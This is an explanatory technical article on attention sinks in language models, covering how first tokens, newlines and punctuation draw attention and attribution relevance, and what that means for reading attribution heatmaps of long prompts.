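# Attention sinks and the relevance that explanations give to first tokens and newlines in long inputs

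## How language models read a long input and how attribution scores are made

Input attribution methods explain a language model's output by scoring how much each piece of the input contributed to it. This number is called an attribution score, or relevance. Language models process text as tokens, which are words, word fragments or punctuation marks. Researchers usually show the scores as a heatmap by colouring the background of each token in the input text. Developers use these heatmaps to find an instruction the model overlooked or the document an answer came from. In long inputs, though, a large part of the relevance often falls on tokens with little or no meaning, such as the marker at the very start.

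Suppose an AI agent manages someone's calendar and messages. Its prompt contains about twelve thousand tokens of instructions, tool descriptions and a log of earlier actions. The agent has just called a tool that does not exist, and an engineer runs an attribution method to find the passage behind the mistake. The resulting heatmap is brightest on the first token and some scattered line breaks, and faint on the tool descriptions. Taken at face value, this means the agent did not use the tool descriptions and relied on the start of the prompt.

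The agent is imaginary, but the prompt length and the bright first token are realistic. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) analysed failures of Qwen3 models on several benchmarks, including the agent benchmark GAIA2, where prompts averaged 12,374 tokens. They report that the beginning-of-sequence token and other special tokens often receive disproportionately large relevance, so they grey those tokens out and scale the colours to the strongest remaining token. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) also skips punctuation and formatting markers, and *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) ignores the beginning-of-sequence token in all its input attributions. Leaving these tokens out makes the picture easier to read, but it doesn't show whether, or in what sense, the model depended on them.

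### From text to logits

Many models place a beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token before every input. In models without one, the first token of the input takes its place. Newlines are also tokens. Chat models add template tokens, which the user never types, to mark where the instructions, the user's message and the model's reply begin and end. All of these, along with full stops and commas, are non-semantic tokens because they have little meaning of their own, though they may still affect the model's computation. Content tokens are those that convey the text's meaning.

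The model converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers, then revises it in a series of layers. Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest model that Tan and colleagues examined, has 28 layers. The vector at one position after one layer is called a hidden state. In early layers, a hidden state mostly reflects the token at its own position, but in later layers it also carries information from earlier positions. Relevance assigned to "position 40" in layer 20 may therefore have little to do with the fortieth token.

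After the last layer, the model compares the final position's hidden state with a stored vector for every entry in its vocabulary. Each comparison yields a logit, the raw score of one candidate for the next token, and a normalising step turns the logits into probabilities. A token whose logit is 1 higher than another's is about 2.7 times as probable. Tan and colleagues analysed only failures in which the wrong token's logit exceeded the right one's by more than 1.

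### One attention head

Attention is the part of a layer that moves information between positions. It runs in many parallel units called heads; Llama-3.2-1B, a small model, has 32 in each of its 16 layers. At every position $i$ a head computes three vectors from the hidden state: a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. The head's output at position $i$ is a weighted sum of values,

$$y_i=\sum_{j\le i}\alpha_{ij}\,v_j,\qquad \alpha_{ij}=\frac{\exp\!\left(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}\right)}{\sum_{n\le i}\exp\!\left(q_i\cdot k_n/\sqrt{d}\right)},$$

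where $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. The weight $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention that position $i$ pays to position $j$, and it is large when the query at $i$ matches the key at $j$. The fraction on the right is the softmax function. It makes every weight positive and makes the weights of each position sum to exactly 1.

The sums stop at $i$ because the causal mask hides later tokens from earlier ones. The first token can attend only to itself, but every later position can attend to it. Each position's attention weights must sum to one, even when it has nothing useful to fetch. Much of the attention from such a position goes to an attention sink, a token that attracts attention regardless of its meaning. The sink is usually the first token. According to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), the first token frequently receives the highest attention in 98% of the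 heads of LLaMA and other widely used models.

A large attention weight does not always mean a large contribution, because the head adds $\alpha_{ij}v_j$ to its output and the value vector $v_j$ may be short. If the first token has a weight of 0.9 and a value vector of length 0.1, it adds a vector of length 0.09. A content token with a weight of 0.1 and a value vector of length 2 adds a vector of length 0.2, more than twice as long. Direction also matters, because contributions that point in opposite directions cancel. The layer then multiplies its heads' outputs by another matrix and adds the result to the hidden state.

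Apart from the mask, nothing in the attention formula depends on word order, so models need a position encoding. GPT-2 learns a vector for each position and adds it to the vector of the token there. Llama models rotate queries and keys by an angle that grows with position, so the match between two tokens depends on the distance between them.

A prompt of 12,374 tokens produces about 77 million attention weights per head, which is too many for anyone to inspect directly. Attribution methods reduce these weights, and everything else in the model, to one number per token.

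### Four families of attribution method

*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) defines a token attribution method as a function that takes a model, an input, the text the model generated and a division of the input into sources, and returns one score per source. The sources may be tokens, sentences or paragraphs. The analyst also has to choose a target, which is the quantity to explain. Tan and colleagues use the logit of the wrong token minus the logit of a correct alternative, so the effects of an input token that raised both equally cancel. *DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the log-probability of an entire response. Scores for different targets explain different quantities, even on the same prompt.

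The methods that need the least computation use the attention weights. An analyst can average them over heads and layers, or multiply them across layers, which is called attention rollout. If position 900 gives position 300 a weight of 0.5, and in the layer below position 300 gives position 20 a weight of 0.4, that path adds 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 to token 20's score. The score is meant to measure how much information flowed from each token. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, object that attention covers only one component of the model and is not specific to an output, so a rollout map is the same for every candidate next token. Attention scores are still used for very long inputs. Tang, Barke and Agarwal (2026), in *Tokengeist*, use them to trace agents' claims back through earlier turns of a conversation, and score whole sentences to reduce the noise from attention spikes on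 punctuation.

Gradient methods rest on calculus. The gradient of the target $F$ with respect to a token's input vector $x_i$ gives the change in $F$ for a tiny change in each component of the vector. Gradient times input multiplies the two and adds up the components,

$$R_i=\sum_k x_{i,k}\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_{i,k}},$$

which estimates how much $F$ would fall if the token's vector shrank to zero, on the assumption that the slope stays the same all the way down. In a deep network it does not. Integrated gradients therefore averages the slope along a straight path from a reference input $x'$ to the real one and multiplies by $x_i-x'_i$. The resulting scores add up to $F(x)-F(x')$, the difference between the target's value on the real input and on the reference. Both are cheap next to removing tokens one at a time, but Achtibat and colleagues found gradient times input noisy on large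 transformers, and integrated gradients did not cure the problem in their experiments.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides up the output score by fixed rules. It starts with the target's value as relevance and moves backward one layer at a time, splitting the relevance of each unit among the units that fed it. A unit with relevance 5 whose two inputs supplied 6 and 4 of its activation passes back 3 and 2. In the ideal case no relevance appears or disappears on the way:

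$$\sum_i R_i^{(l-1)}=\sum_j R_j^{(l)}.$$

The scores can then be read as shares of the output the model produced. Standard LRP rules did not suit the softmax, the multiplication of queries by keys or the normalisation steps of a transformer, so Achtibat and colleagues derived new ones and called the result AttnLRP. It needs about as much computation as a single backward pass. Relevance is not strictly conserved, because constant terms in the network absorb part of it. The amount of relevance that reaches a sink token also depends on the rules used.

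Removal methods change the input and run the model again. For a source $s$, input $X$ and response $Y$, the simplest score is the loss of log-probability,

$$\Delta_s=\log p(Y\mid X)-\log p(Y\mid X\text{ without }s).$$

Removing a token and rerunning the model measures its effect directly, but testing every token of a 12,374-token prompt one by one would take 12,374 runs. A common way to reduce the number of runs is to remove random groups of sources and fit a linear model that predicts the effects. Removal can also be defined in different ways. Cutting a passage out moves everything after it forward, whereas Liang and colleagues overwrite the chosen tokens with end-of-sequence tokens, which keeps every other token in place. Their hybrid method, DeltaTrace, runs the model on the original and overwritten inputs, measures the difference in the target, and divides that difference among the tokens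 in one backward pass, using the slope between the two runs instead of the slope at a single point.

### Reliance

Reliance is causal, meaning that a model relies on a token or passage for an output if changing that text in a stated way would change the output. Cohen-Wang and colleagues use a version of this definition, in which a model is influenced by tokens whose removal would substantially affect what it generates. Other changes are possible, such as rewriting a clause of a contract or moving it to another page, and a model's answer might respond to one of these changes and not the others. This is the basis for distinguishing between reliance on what a passage says and reliance on where it appears.

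An attribution score from a single run is evidence about what would happen in a second run with part of the input removed or masked, but it can mislead. For example, if a head gives 0.99 of its attention to one token, the slope of that weight with respect to its query–key match is 0.99 × 0.01, or about 0.01, so almost no gradient passes through the softmax. Yet masking the token would send 99% of the head's attention elsewhere. Scores based on removal can also mislead. If a contract states a deadline twice, deleting either statement may leave the answer unchanged. A method that removes one source at a time will then score both near zero, although the answer depends on at least one of them being present.

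The quality of the evidence depends on the method and the task. In a small sample of 60 failures, Tan and colleagues masked the highest-scoring tokens until the model's top choice moved away from the wrong token. With AttnLRP scores, this took 1.7 tokens on average and worked in every case. With plain gradients, it took 3.7 tokens and worked in 96.7% of cases. Liang and colleagues compared seven methods on 48 questions from HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions require combining facts from several passages. AttnLRP did best at finding the facts that annotators had marked as necessary, with its top-ranked sentences including all of them for 42 of the 48 questions. But it came last on the same questions when they masked the top-ranked tokens step by step and measured how quickly the response lost probability.

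These results need not conflict. Annotators mark what a human reader would need, and a model may reach its answer in a different way. Only the masking test measures what the model relies on, and it does so only for one kind of change, overwriting tokens with end-of-sequence tokens while the model's own response stays fixed. Fixing the response matters because removing a fact from the prompt can have little effect if the model has already restated it in its reasoning. This may partly explain why removing tokens did badly on another task, which involved following a chain of variable assignments through a text. It recovered about 30% of the relevant assignments, while AttnLRP recovered 79%.

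The same doubt applies to the bright first token in the agent's heatmap. In one failure on a mathematics benchmark, Tan and colleagues found that relevance came overwhelmingly from internal biases, most notably the BOS token, and little came from the reasoning in the prompt. They concluded that the model was inherently predisposed toward the wrong answer. That could be right, but the relevance score alone doesn't establish it. Testing it would require changing the BOS token or the attention it receives.

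### The dispute over attention as explanation

The public dispute over whether scores show what a model relies on began with attention weights. In 2019 Jain and Wallace argued that the weights often fail to explain predictions, since very different attention distributions can yield equivalent predictions. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied, according to *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025), that attention offers an explanation and never had to be the only one. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) still calls the matter contested, and notes that most of the early evidence came from encoder models doing classification rather than text generation. Recent work mostly uses attention as one part of an explanation method. *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and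 vision transformers* (2025) looks for ways to build it into established methods. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that a plain average over heads can be quite inaccurate, but that attention predicts the effect of removals about as well as methods that need far more computation, once each head has a weight learned from removal experiments. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, compared four measures by blanking out the value vectors of high- and low-scoring tokens, in four models and on texts of up to 512 tokens. Raw attention did worst. Results improved when the measure included the length of the value vectors, and again when it included their direction. They left sink tokens out of the main comparison because deleting those tokens hurt the attention-based measures disproportionately, which would have confounded a test of semantic importance.

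## What an attention sink is and why the first token becomes one

To leave sink tokens out of their comparison, Cunningham and Muça Cirone first had to decide which tokens were sinks. They went by resemblance, and counted any token whose vector pointed in almost the same direction as that of the BOS token (a cosine similarity above 0.95). Most researchers go by the attention a token receives, with a measure that comes from Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*. For a text of $T$ tokens, take one head and average the attention that position $k$ receives from itself and from every later position:

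$$\bar\alpha_k=\frac{1}{T-k+1}\sum_{i=k}^{T}\alpha_{ik}.$$

The head has a sink at position $k$ if this average exceeds a threshold $\epsilon$. In a model with $L$ layers of $H$ heads, the sink rate of position $k$ is the share of heads that pass:

$$\mathrm{Sink}_k^{\epsilon}=\frac{1}{LH}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{1}\!\left[\bar\alpha_k^{(l,h)}>\epsilon\right].$$

Gu and colleagues set $\epsilon$ to 0.3, though they concede that there is no principled way to choose the best value. They wanted a strict threshold whose results depended little on text length, but they still compare models only at a fixed length, such as 64 tokens.

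The sink rate is the share of heads whose average attention to the first token exceeds a threshold, and it depends heavily on the threshold chosen. At 0.3, Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, measured a sink rate of 93.69% for the first position of Llama-3.1-8B, or about 959 of its 1,024 heads. At 0.8, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, measured 45.97% for the same model, or about 471 heads. The two teams used different texts, which may explain part of the gap, but the figures are consistent with roughly half the heads giving the first token between 30% and 80% of their attention on average. At the lower threshold, a head that averages 0.31 counts the same as one that averages 0.99.

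Text length also affects whether a head appears to have a sink. A head that spreads its attention evenly over the available tokens gives the first token an average of 0.07 in a 64-token text but 0.21 in a 16-token text, because early positions have few tokens to attend to and make up more of the shorter text. A threshold of 0.2 would therefore wrongly identify a sink in the shorter text. Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026) warn about this effect in *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*, and checked that their findings held at thresholds from 0.2 to 0.5.

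Sinks develop during training. When Gu and colleagues trained a 60-million-parameter model from scratch, its sink appeared between the 1,000th and 2,000th training steps and then grew. They found sinks even in Pythia-14M, a very small model, and instruction tuning changed sink rates little. LLaMA3-8B had a first-position sink rate of 91% on sequences of random tokens, against 99% on natural language, so sinks don't require meaningful text.

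### The StreamingLLM experiment

The term "attention sink" comes from work on chatbots that have to run for a very long time. While a model generates text, it stores the key and value vectors of earlier tokens in a cache, which grows with the conversation. One way to save memory is to keep only the most recent tokens. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, tried this with Llama-2-13B on a 65,000-token book, using a 1,024-token cache. They measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely candidates the model is choosing among at each step, so lower is better.

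| Tokens in the cache | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| 1,024 most recent | 5158.07 |
| First 4 and 1,020 most recent | 5.40 |
| 4 newlines in place of the first 4, and 1,020 most recent | 5.60 |

The model broke down once its opening tokens had left the cache. Keeping the first four in the cache was enough to restore it, and putting four newlines in their place worked nearly as well. Newlines carry no information about the book, so almost none of the damage came from losing the information in the first four tokens. The model needed some tokens there to absorb surplus attention, which is sink dependence rather than reliance on a token's meaning. Xiao and colleagues used this result to build a method called StreamingLLM, and ran several models on up to 4 million tokens.

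The size of the effect varies by model. With no opening tokens in a cache of 2,048, MPT-7B had a perplexity of 460.29, but Falcon-7B only 17.90 and Pythia-12B 21.62. Keeping one opening token lowered these to 14.99, 12.12 and 11.95, and keeping more barely helped. Llama-2-7B, with a cache of 4,096, needed several. Its perplexity fell from 3359.95 with none to 11.88 with one, 10.51 with two and 9.59 with four. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to training data. The Llama-2 developers added a start marker to each paragraph before cutting the text into chunks, so most chunks began with an arbitrary token and no single token could become the sink.

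Xiao and colleagues concluded that the absolute position of the opening tokens matters more than their meaning. Their experiment supports the claim about meaning better than the claim about position. The newlines replaced the original tokens in the same positions, so the test doesn't separate the effect of the kind of token from the effect of its position. Separating them would require putting ordinary words in the first four positions, or newlines somewhere else. In some models newlines attract attention at any position, though later work found that Llama-2-13B is not one of them.

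The experiment also doesn't show that the model looked back 65,000 tokens. StreamingLLM numbers positions within the cache, so the position encoding places the four kept tokens directly before the recent ones. In another condition, Xiao and colleagues left out the original opening and recomputed all the keys and values in the window from only that window's tokens at every step. This was slow, but perplexity was about as good as with StreamingLLM. The first token of each window had become the first token of the model's input, and could serve as the sink.

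Perplexity over a whole book is also an average. It leaves open whether some particular prediction depended on what the opening said.

### Why a head uses the first token

Xiao and colleagues attributed sinks to softmax, which makes a head's attention weights sum to one even when no token is useful to it. They argued that the surplus attention goes to the opening tokens because nearly every later position can attend to them. Gu and colleagues tested the role of visibility by changing the attention mask. In prefix language models, the tokens of an opening passage can attend to one another, and every later token can attend to all of them. With a five-token prefix, sinks appeared among the prefix tokens, not only on the first. *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) reports a sharper contrast in Stable Diffusion 3, an image generator without a causal mask, where the strongest sink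 was at the first position less than 0.1% of the time.

A sink also needs a key that matches most queries. Write $s_{ij}=q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt d$ for the score that position $i$ gives position $j$ before the softmax. The first token's share of the attention is then

$$\alpha_{i1}=\frac{1}{1+\sum_{j=2}^{i}\exp(s_{ij}-s_{i1})}.$$

Attention weights depend only on the differences between scores. If the first token's score is 6 higher than every other score, its weight is about 403 times that of each other token. It gets 80% of the attention against 100 other tokens, but only 4% against 10,000. It would need a margin of about 10.6 to keep 80% in the longer text. Strong sinks in long prompts therefore require either a very well-matched key or many other keys that match badly.

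Gu and colleagues traced the margin in LLaMA3-8B to the angle between the first token's key and the queries of later tokens. A score is the length of the query times the length of the key times the cosine of the angle between them, divided by $\sqrt d$. The first token's key is shorter than other keys, which by itself would lower its scores, but the small angle more than makes up for this. In *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs*, Yoo, Jang and Chung (2026) set the single largest coordinate of the sink's key to zero in Qwen2.5-Omni, a model that takes video, audio and text. Attention to the sink mostly disappeared, and accuracy on one video benchmark fell from 65.79% to 61.31%.

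The last ingredient is a short value vector, which lets a head attend almost entirely to the sink and still add very little to the hidden state. Barbero and colleagues give an example from the first layer of Gemma 7B. When the previous token is an apostrophe, one head attends to it sharply, and the apostrophe has the longest value vector in the example. At other positions the same head attends to BOS, which has the shortest value vector, so the head adds almost nothing to the hidden state there.

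### Massive activations

The first token's key and value come from a hidden state in which a few coordinates are enormous, as Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*. They call a coordinate a massive activation if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median of the hidden state. For a short sentence in Llama-2-7B, at most four of some 40,000 coordinates qualified. The largest was 2,622 and the median was 0.2. The massive activations always fell in dimensions 1415 and 2533. In Llama-2-13B and GPT-2, only the first token has them. In other models, some punctuation marks, newlines or function words have them too, and these tokens also attract attention.

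Each layer rescales a token's hidden state to a standard size before computing its key and value. When a few coordinates are thousands of times larger than the rest, the rescaled vector consists almost entirely of those coordinates. The resulting key is very different from the keys of ordinary tokens, and the queries of later tokens can align with it. Sun and colleagues saw attention concentrate on tokens with these massive activations only in the layers after the activations appeared.

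They then tested what the activations do by overwriting them in one layer, the one where they first appear.

| Llama-2-13B | Perplexity on WikiText | Mean accuracy on five tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| Massive activations set to zero | 5729 | 37.50% |
| Massive activations set to their mean | 4.88 | 71.92% |

Llama-2-7B behaved the same way, and zeroing made its perplexity too large to represent. As a control, Sun and colleagues zeroed an equal number of coordinates of about median size, and performance did not drop. The means came from 100 unrelated texts. So the model needs very large numbers in those places but does not use their small variation between texts. These large numbers act as a bias, a constant that is part of the model but is stored in the hidden state of an input token.

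The result for zeroing doesn't hold for every model. Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, repeated both interventions on a much wider range of models, with BOS included. Zeroing raised the WikiText perplexity of LLaMA-3.2-1B from 9.07 to 6,249, and that of Mistral-7B-v0.3 from 4.99 to 26 million. But Falcon-7B's perplexity rose only from 10.89 to about 110, Gemma-2-9B's from 6.38 to 7.09, and Phi-4's from 6.08 to 6.23. They found no clear indicator of which models zeroing would harm. Setting the activations to their mean was harmless in almost all their tests, so it is safer to generalise that massive activations are constant than that they are important.

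Models also differ in how the activations build up. In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) traced them to the seventh layer of Qwen3-4B, where the normalisation step picks out the first token and the feed-forward part then enlarges its activations by a factor of hundreds. They report one such layer across model families, whereas Owen and colleagues observed several successive jumps in Falcon-2-11B.

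### Why the BOS state is the same for every prompt

For BOS, the constancy follows from the causal mask and needs no experiment. Its starting vector, before the first layer, is the same every time because the token and its position are the same. In each layer, the first position can attend only to itself, so its attention weight is $\alpha_{11}=1$ and every head returns

$$y_1=\sum_{j\le 1}\alpha_{1j}v_j=v_1.$$

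The value $v_1$ depends only on the first position's own hidden state. Normalisation, the feed-forward part and the additions that make up the rest of the layer handle each position separately. The new state is therefore a fixed function of the old one,

$$h_1^{(l)}=G_l\!\left(h_1^{(l-1)}\right),$$

where $G_l$ depends on the model's weights and on nothing else in the input. The same starting vector gives the same state after layer 1, hence the same state after layer 2, and so on to the top. A contract and a Python program produce identical BOS keys and values in every head, apart from rounding.

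BOS adds $\alpha_{i1}v_1$ to a later position $i$. The vector $v_1$ is constant for a given model, and only the weight $\alpha_{i1}$ changes with the prompt, through the query at $i$ and the keys of the other tokens. BOS therefore cannot hold a summary of the prompt or any fact from it. The weight can still reflect the text, as in the Gemma head that attends to BOS when there is no apostrophe.

The argument needs a causal mask and a fixed first token. If a model has no BOS, the first token's state depends on which token it is, but not on later tokens. In practice this dependence nearly vanishes. Shi and colleagues found that in Qwen3-4B, which has no BOS, the first token's state kept almost the same size and direction across different tasks and inputs once the massive activations had formed. Peng and colleagues removed BOS from Llama-3.1-8B and found that the states of different first tokens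 converged on one direction within two layers.

### How the first position becomes recognisable

If an arbitrary token ends up in that fixed state, the model must have some way of detecting that it comes first. Peng and colleagues trace this to the mask. A head's output at a late position averages many value vectors that point in different directions and partly cancel. At the first position there is only one vector and nothing cancels. They model this by supposing that all value vectors have length 1 and share a common direction, with which each has cosine $c$. The expected squared length of the output is then

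$$c^2+(1-c^2)\sum_j \alpha_{ij}^2.$$

At the first position, the sum and the length are both 1. For $c=0.5$ and attention spread evenly over 64 tokens, the sum is 1/64 and the length is about 0.51. In the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B, without BOS, the measured length falls from 0.87 at the first position to 0.59 at the 65th. Feed-forward parts in the first two layers then amplify this difference into the huge fixed state.

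Kiya and colleagues tested the idea by forcing the token at position 16 to attend only to itself, as a first token does, in texts without BOS. The share of heads with a sink at that position rose from 0.1% to 74% in Llama-3.2-3B, from zero to 51% in Qwen2-7B, and only from 4% to 15% in Mistral-7B-v0.3. They also gave the first token's key a different, random position in the rotary position encoding (RoPE). This did not substantially weaken the sink in any of the five models, and hardly changed it in Llama-3.2-3B (92% before, 91% after).

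Sequences that repeat a single token give further support. Gu and colleagues proved that in a model with rotary encoding, all the hidden states in such a sequence are equal, because an average of identical value vectors is that same vector whatever the weights. All the positions develop massive activations, so attention doesn't favour the first position, and its sink rate in LLaMA3-8B drops from 99% to zero. GPT2-XL still had a rate of 62% on such sequences because its learned position vectors make the repeated tokens differ inside the model.

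GPT-2 identifies the first position differently, through its position vector. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, measured the average attention to the first token on 300 short texts and code samples. Blanking the token's own embedding left 99.7% of that attention, while replacing the position vector for position 1 with the one for position 2 left 3.0%. The first feed-forward layer turns the position-1 vector into massive activations that match a constant GPT-2 adds to all its queries. Llama has no such position vectors and still forms sinks, so no single circuit explains all of them.

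### Conflicting results on removing BOS

Published results on removing BOS look contradictory. In some experiments the model collapses, in others the sink persists, and in one model the sink vanishes and predictions improve slightly. The results differ partly because the researchers removed different things. Xiao and colleagues deleted cached vectors after the model had computed them. The remaining tokens had already mixed with their predecessors, so none of them had a first token's key. When a prompt instead starts without BOS, the next token moves into first place, attends only to itself and can become the sink.

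The rest of the disagreement comes from differences between models. In the table, the Llama and Mistral rows are from Peng and colleagues. The rows on small models are from Barbero and colleagues, who trained 120-million-parameter models with BOS in different places. All rates use the 0.3 threshold. Loss is the average negative log-probability of the correct token and is comparable only within a row.

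| Model | Sink rate with BOS | Sink rate without | Loss with BOS | Loss without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 93.69% | 89.40% | 2.66 | 2.79 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 90.32% | 79.49% | 3.22 | 3.32 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 87.45% | 1.87% | 2.44 | 2.39 |
| Small model, BOS always first in training | 90.84% | 0.05% | 2.69 | 7.56 |
| Small model, BOS before each document, documents masked from one another | 83.33% | 50.24% | 2.67 | 2.68 |

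Without BOS, the Llama models lose sinks only in the first two layers. From the third layer on, Llama-3.1-8B has a sink rate of 95.39% with BOS and 95.35% without, which is consistent with a two-layer circuit that works for any first token. Results from the small models suggest why other models lack such a circuit. Models trained with BOS at the start of every sequence learned to make a sink only from BOS, while those trained on some sequences that started with other tokens learned to use whichever token came first.

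Kiya and colleagues separated the effect of the BOS embedding from that of the first position by swapping BOS with the token at position 16. In Llama-3.2-3B, 89% of heads then had a sink at the first position and 43% had one at BOS in its new place. (These add up to more than 100% because one head can exceed the threshold at both positions.) In Mistral, the figures were 17% and 64%. Sinks depend on both the embedding and the position in both models, but in Mistral they depend mainly on the embedding.

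Mistral remains the odd case. Peng and colleagues suggest that it did not learn a positional sink because it was trained with a sliding attention window, which eventually hides the first token, but they did not train a model to test this. Mistral's sink disappears almost as completely as the sink in the small model with BOS always first, but the small model's loss nearly triples while Mistral's falls slightly. So the measured drop in sinks does not reliably predict damage to the output.

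### What sinks are for

The apostrophe head supports the view that a sink lets a head switch off. Barbero and colleagues make this part of a broader account, in which sinks slow the mixing of information between tokens. Each layer of attention mixes this information, and in a deep model with a long input, repeated mixing can make the tokens' states too similar to tell apart. Barbero and colleagues derive an upper limit on how much a small change to one token can affect another token's final state by adding up the products of attention weights along every path between the two tokens. On a two-step path with weights 0.5 and 0.4, the product is 0.2. If sinks absorb most of the attention and both weights shrink tenfold, the product is 0.002. The limit doesn't account for any change in the attention weights themselves.

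As evidence, they changed one word in Gemma 7B's input, such as "greatest" to "best", tracked the effect through the layers, and found that it spread much further when BOS was missing. They also trained small models on the same number of tokens but with different context lengths. Models trained with a context of 128 tokens developed almost no sinks, while those with longer contexts developed many. In the Llama 3.1 models, the sink rate at the 0.8 threshold rises from 46% for the 8-billion-parameter model to 73% for 70 billion and 78% for 405 billion.

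The training runs are the strongest evidence, since only the context length varied. The Gemma test compares a normal model with one in a condition that may never have occurred in its training. Owen and colleagues found that BOS matters a good deal to some Gemma models, so some of the extra spreading could be general disruption. The Llama comparison fits the over-mixing account, but the three models differ in depth, width and number of heads all at once. The over-mixing account is compatible with the switched-off head, because a head that is off does no mixing. It also gives a reason to expect more switched-off heads in larger models and longer contexts.

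*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves that a softmax model must form an attention sink to solve some tasks. In the task it studies, the input is a BOS token followed by random vectors, one of which carries a trigger mark. The model must output the average of the non-BOS vectors so far at the trigger, and zero everywhere else. If a one-layer model put a fair share of its attention on ordinary tokens at a non-trigger position, it would have to map those tokens to values near zero to keep the output near zero. But it uses the same values to compute the average at the trigger, so that average would be wrong. As the worst-case error goes to zero, the attention to BOS at every non-trigger position must therefore approach 1.

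For models with several layers, the theorem guarantees only that at least one layer has a sink at one such position. Ran-Milo also constructs a model that solves the task perfectly with no attention to BOS. It replaces softmax with ReLU attention, whose weights can all be zero. This isolates the requirement that weights sum to one as the cause. Gu and colleagues likewise found that language models of up to 1 billion parameters formed no sinks when trained with unnormalised sigmoid attention. Other designs avoid sinks with gates or a learned sink term.

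The theorems cover only attention layers, on an artificial task. They show that a head needs a sink if it must sometimes do nothing and sometimes copy content. The Gemma head is of this type, but the theorems don't show how many of the 959 sink heads in Llama-3.1-8B are also of this type.

### Small value vectors that still matter

All these accounts treat the sink's value vector as approximately zero. Two studies from 2026 suggest that it may not be small enough to ignore. In Llama-3.1-8B, Cunningham and Muça Cirone found that the first token's value vector tends to point away from the others. Its cosine similarity with the values of later tokens is about −0.2, while those values have a cosine similarity of about +0.2 with one another. They then shrank the first token's value toward zero in layers 2 to 30 and left its key unchanged. Perplexity rose steadily as the value shrank, so the vector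 does contribute to the model's predictions.

They propose that the sink cancels noise. A head that is supposed to be off still gives many tokens a little attention. Because the values of these tokens lean the same way, the small contributions add up, and the sink's value pushes against the sum. If $\alpha$ is the sink's share of attention, $s$ the length of its value, $\kappa$ the typical length of the other values and $\gamma$ the average dot product between the sink's value and theirs, the length of the head's output is approximately

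$$\sqrt{\alpha^2s^2+2\alpha(1-\alpha)\gamma+(1-\alpha)^2\kappa^2}.$$

With $s=0.2$, $\kappa=1$ and $\gamma=-0.04$ (a cosine of −0.2), the output is shortest at $\alpha\approx0.93$, where its length is 0.185, compared with 0.2 when the sink receives all the attention. The difference is small in this example, but it means that a head at full sink attention still adds a short, constant vector. Cunningham and Muça Cirone measured the minimum directly in one head of Llama-3.1-8B and found that it occurs at a sink share well below 1.

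Yoo and colleagues tested whether attention to the sink means that a head is idle by deleting whole heads from Qwen2.5-Omni, one at a time. If it does, deleting heads with high sink scores should change little. Deleting one head with a score of 0.76 improved the summed accuracy on two tests of audio-visual hallucination by 1.36 points, while deleting another with a score of 0.78 lowered it by 3.91 points. Yoo and colleagues describe the sink's value vector as a shared bias added to every token's output, because most tokens attend strongly to the sink. Turning the other tokens' head outputs slightly toward that vector raised accuracy on one of the tests from 80.11% to 80.81%.

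The deletions show that a high sink score is a poor indicator of whether a model can do without a head. They are weaker evidence about the value vector, because deleting a head also removes whatever it fetches at the positions where it is active. Cunningham and Muça Cirone avoided that problem by shrinking only the value vector, so their result is better evidence that the first token affects the output in ways other than absorbing attention.

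## Newlines, punctuation and chat-template tokens: three different roles

The calendar agent's heatmap was bright on the first token and on a few scattered line breaks. The argument about BOS doesn't apply to those line breaks. Nothing comes before BOS, so its hidden state can't contain anything from the prompt, but the hidden state of a line break halfway down can contain information from all the thousands of tokens before it.

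Researchers have found three roles for newlines and punctuation marks. Some act as additional sinks, taking surplus attention as BOS does, and a model that relies on them for this has sink dependence. Some store a summary of the preceding text in their hidden states for later tokens to use, so a model that relies on them is relying on what the earlier text says. A newline can also mark position, which lets the model work out how far along the current line it is. In that case, the model relies on where the newline is. The same token can have different roles in different heads or layers.

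### Full stops as sinks

In Mistral-7B, a full stop can play the role of BOS. *House of Cards* (Oh, Shin and Oh, 2024) tests the model on a short text with BOS in different places. Without BOS, massive activations appeared at the first full stop and not at the first token. When BOS came first, they appeared at BOS and not at the full stop. When BOS came somewhere after the full stop, they appeared at both.

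This may explain the odd result for Mistral in the experiments on removing BOS, where the first-position sink rate fell from 87% to 2% but the loss did not rise. That rate counts only attention to the first position, so it would not include a sink that had moved to the first full stop, where the heads' surplus attention could still go. The two teams used different texts, so this remains a guess.

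OLMo-7B has no BOS token, and both its first token and a full stop can be sinks. In *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024) tested the model at successive points in its training with the text "Summer is warm. Winter is cold." In layer 24, the sink tokens soon received between 90% and 100% of the attention, averaged over heads, and their value vectors became much smaller than those of the other tokens. In the fully trained model, the attention scores for the sink tokens were nearly the same whichever of 128 random tokens was appended to the text. If the heads had been retrieving specific information from the full stop, the scores should have varied more.

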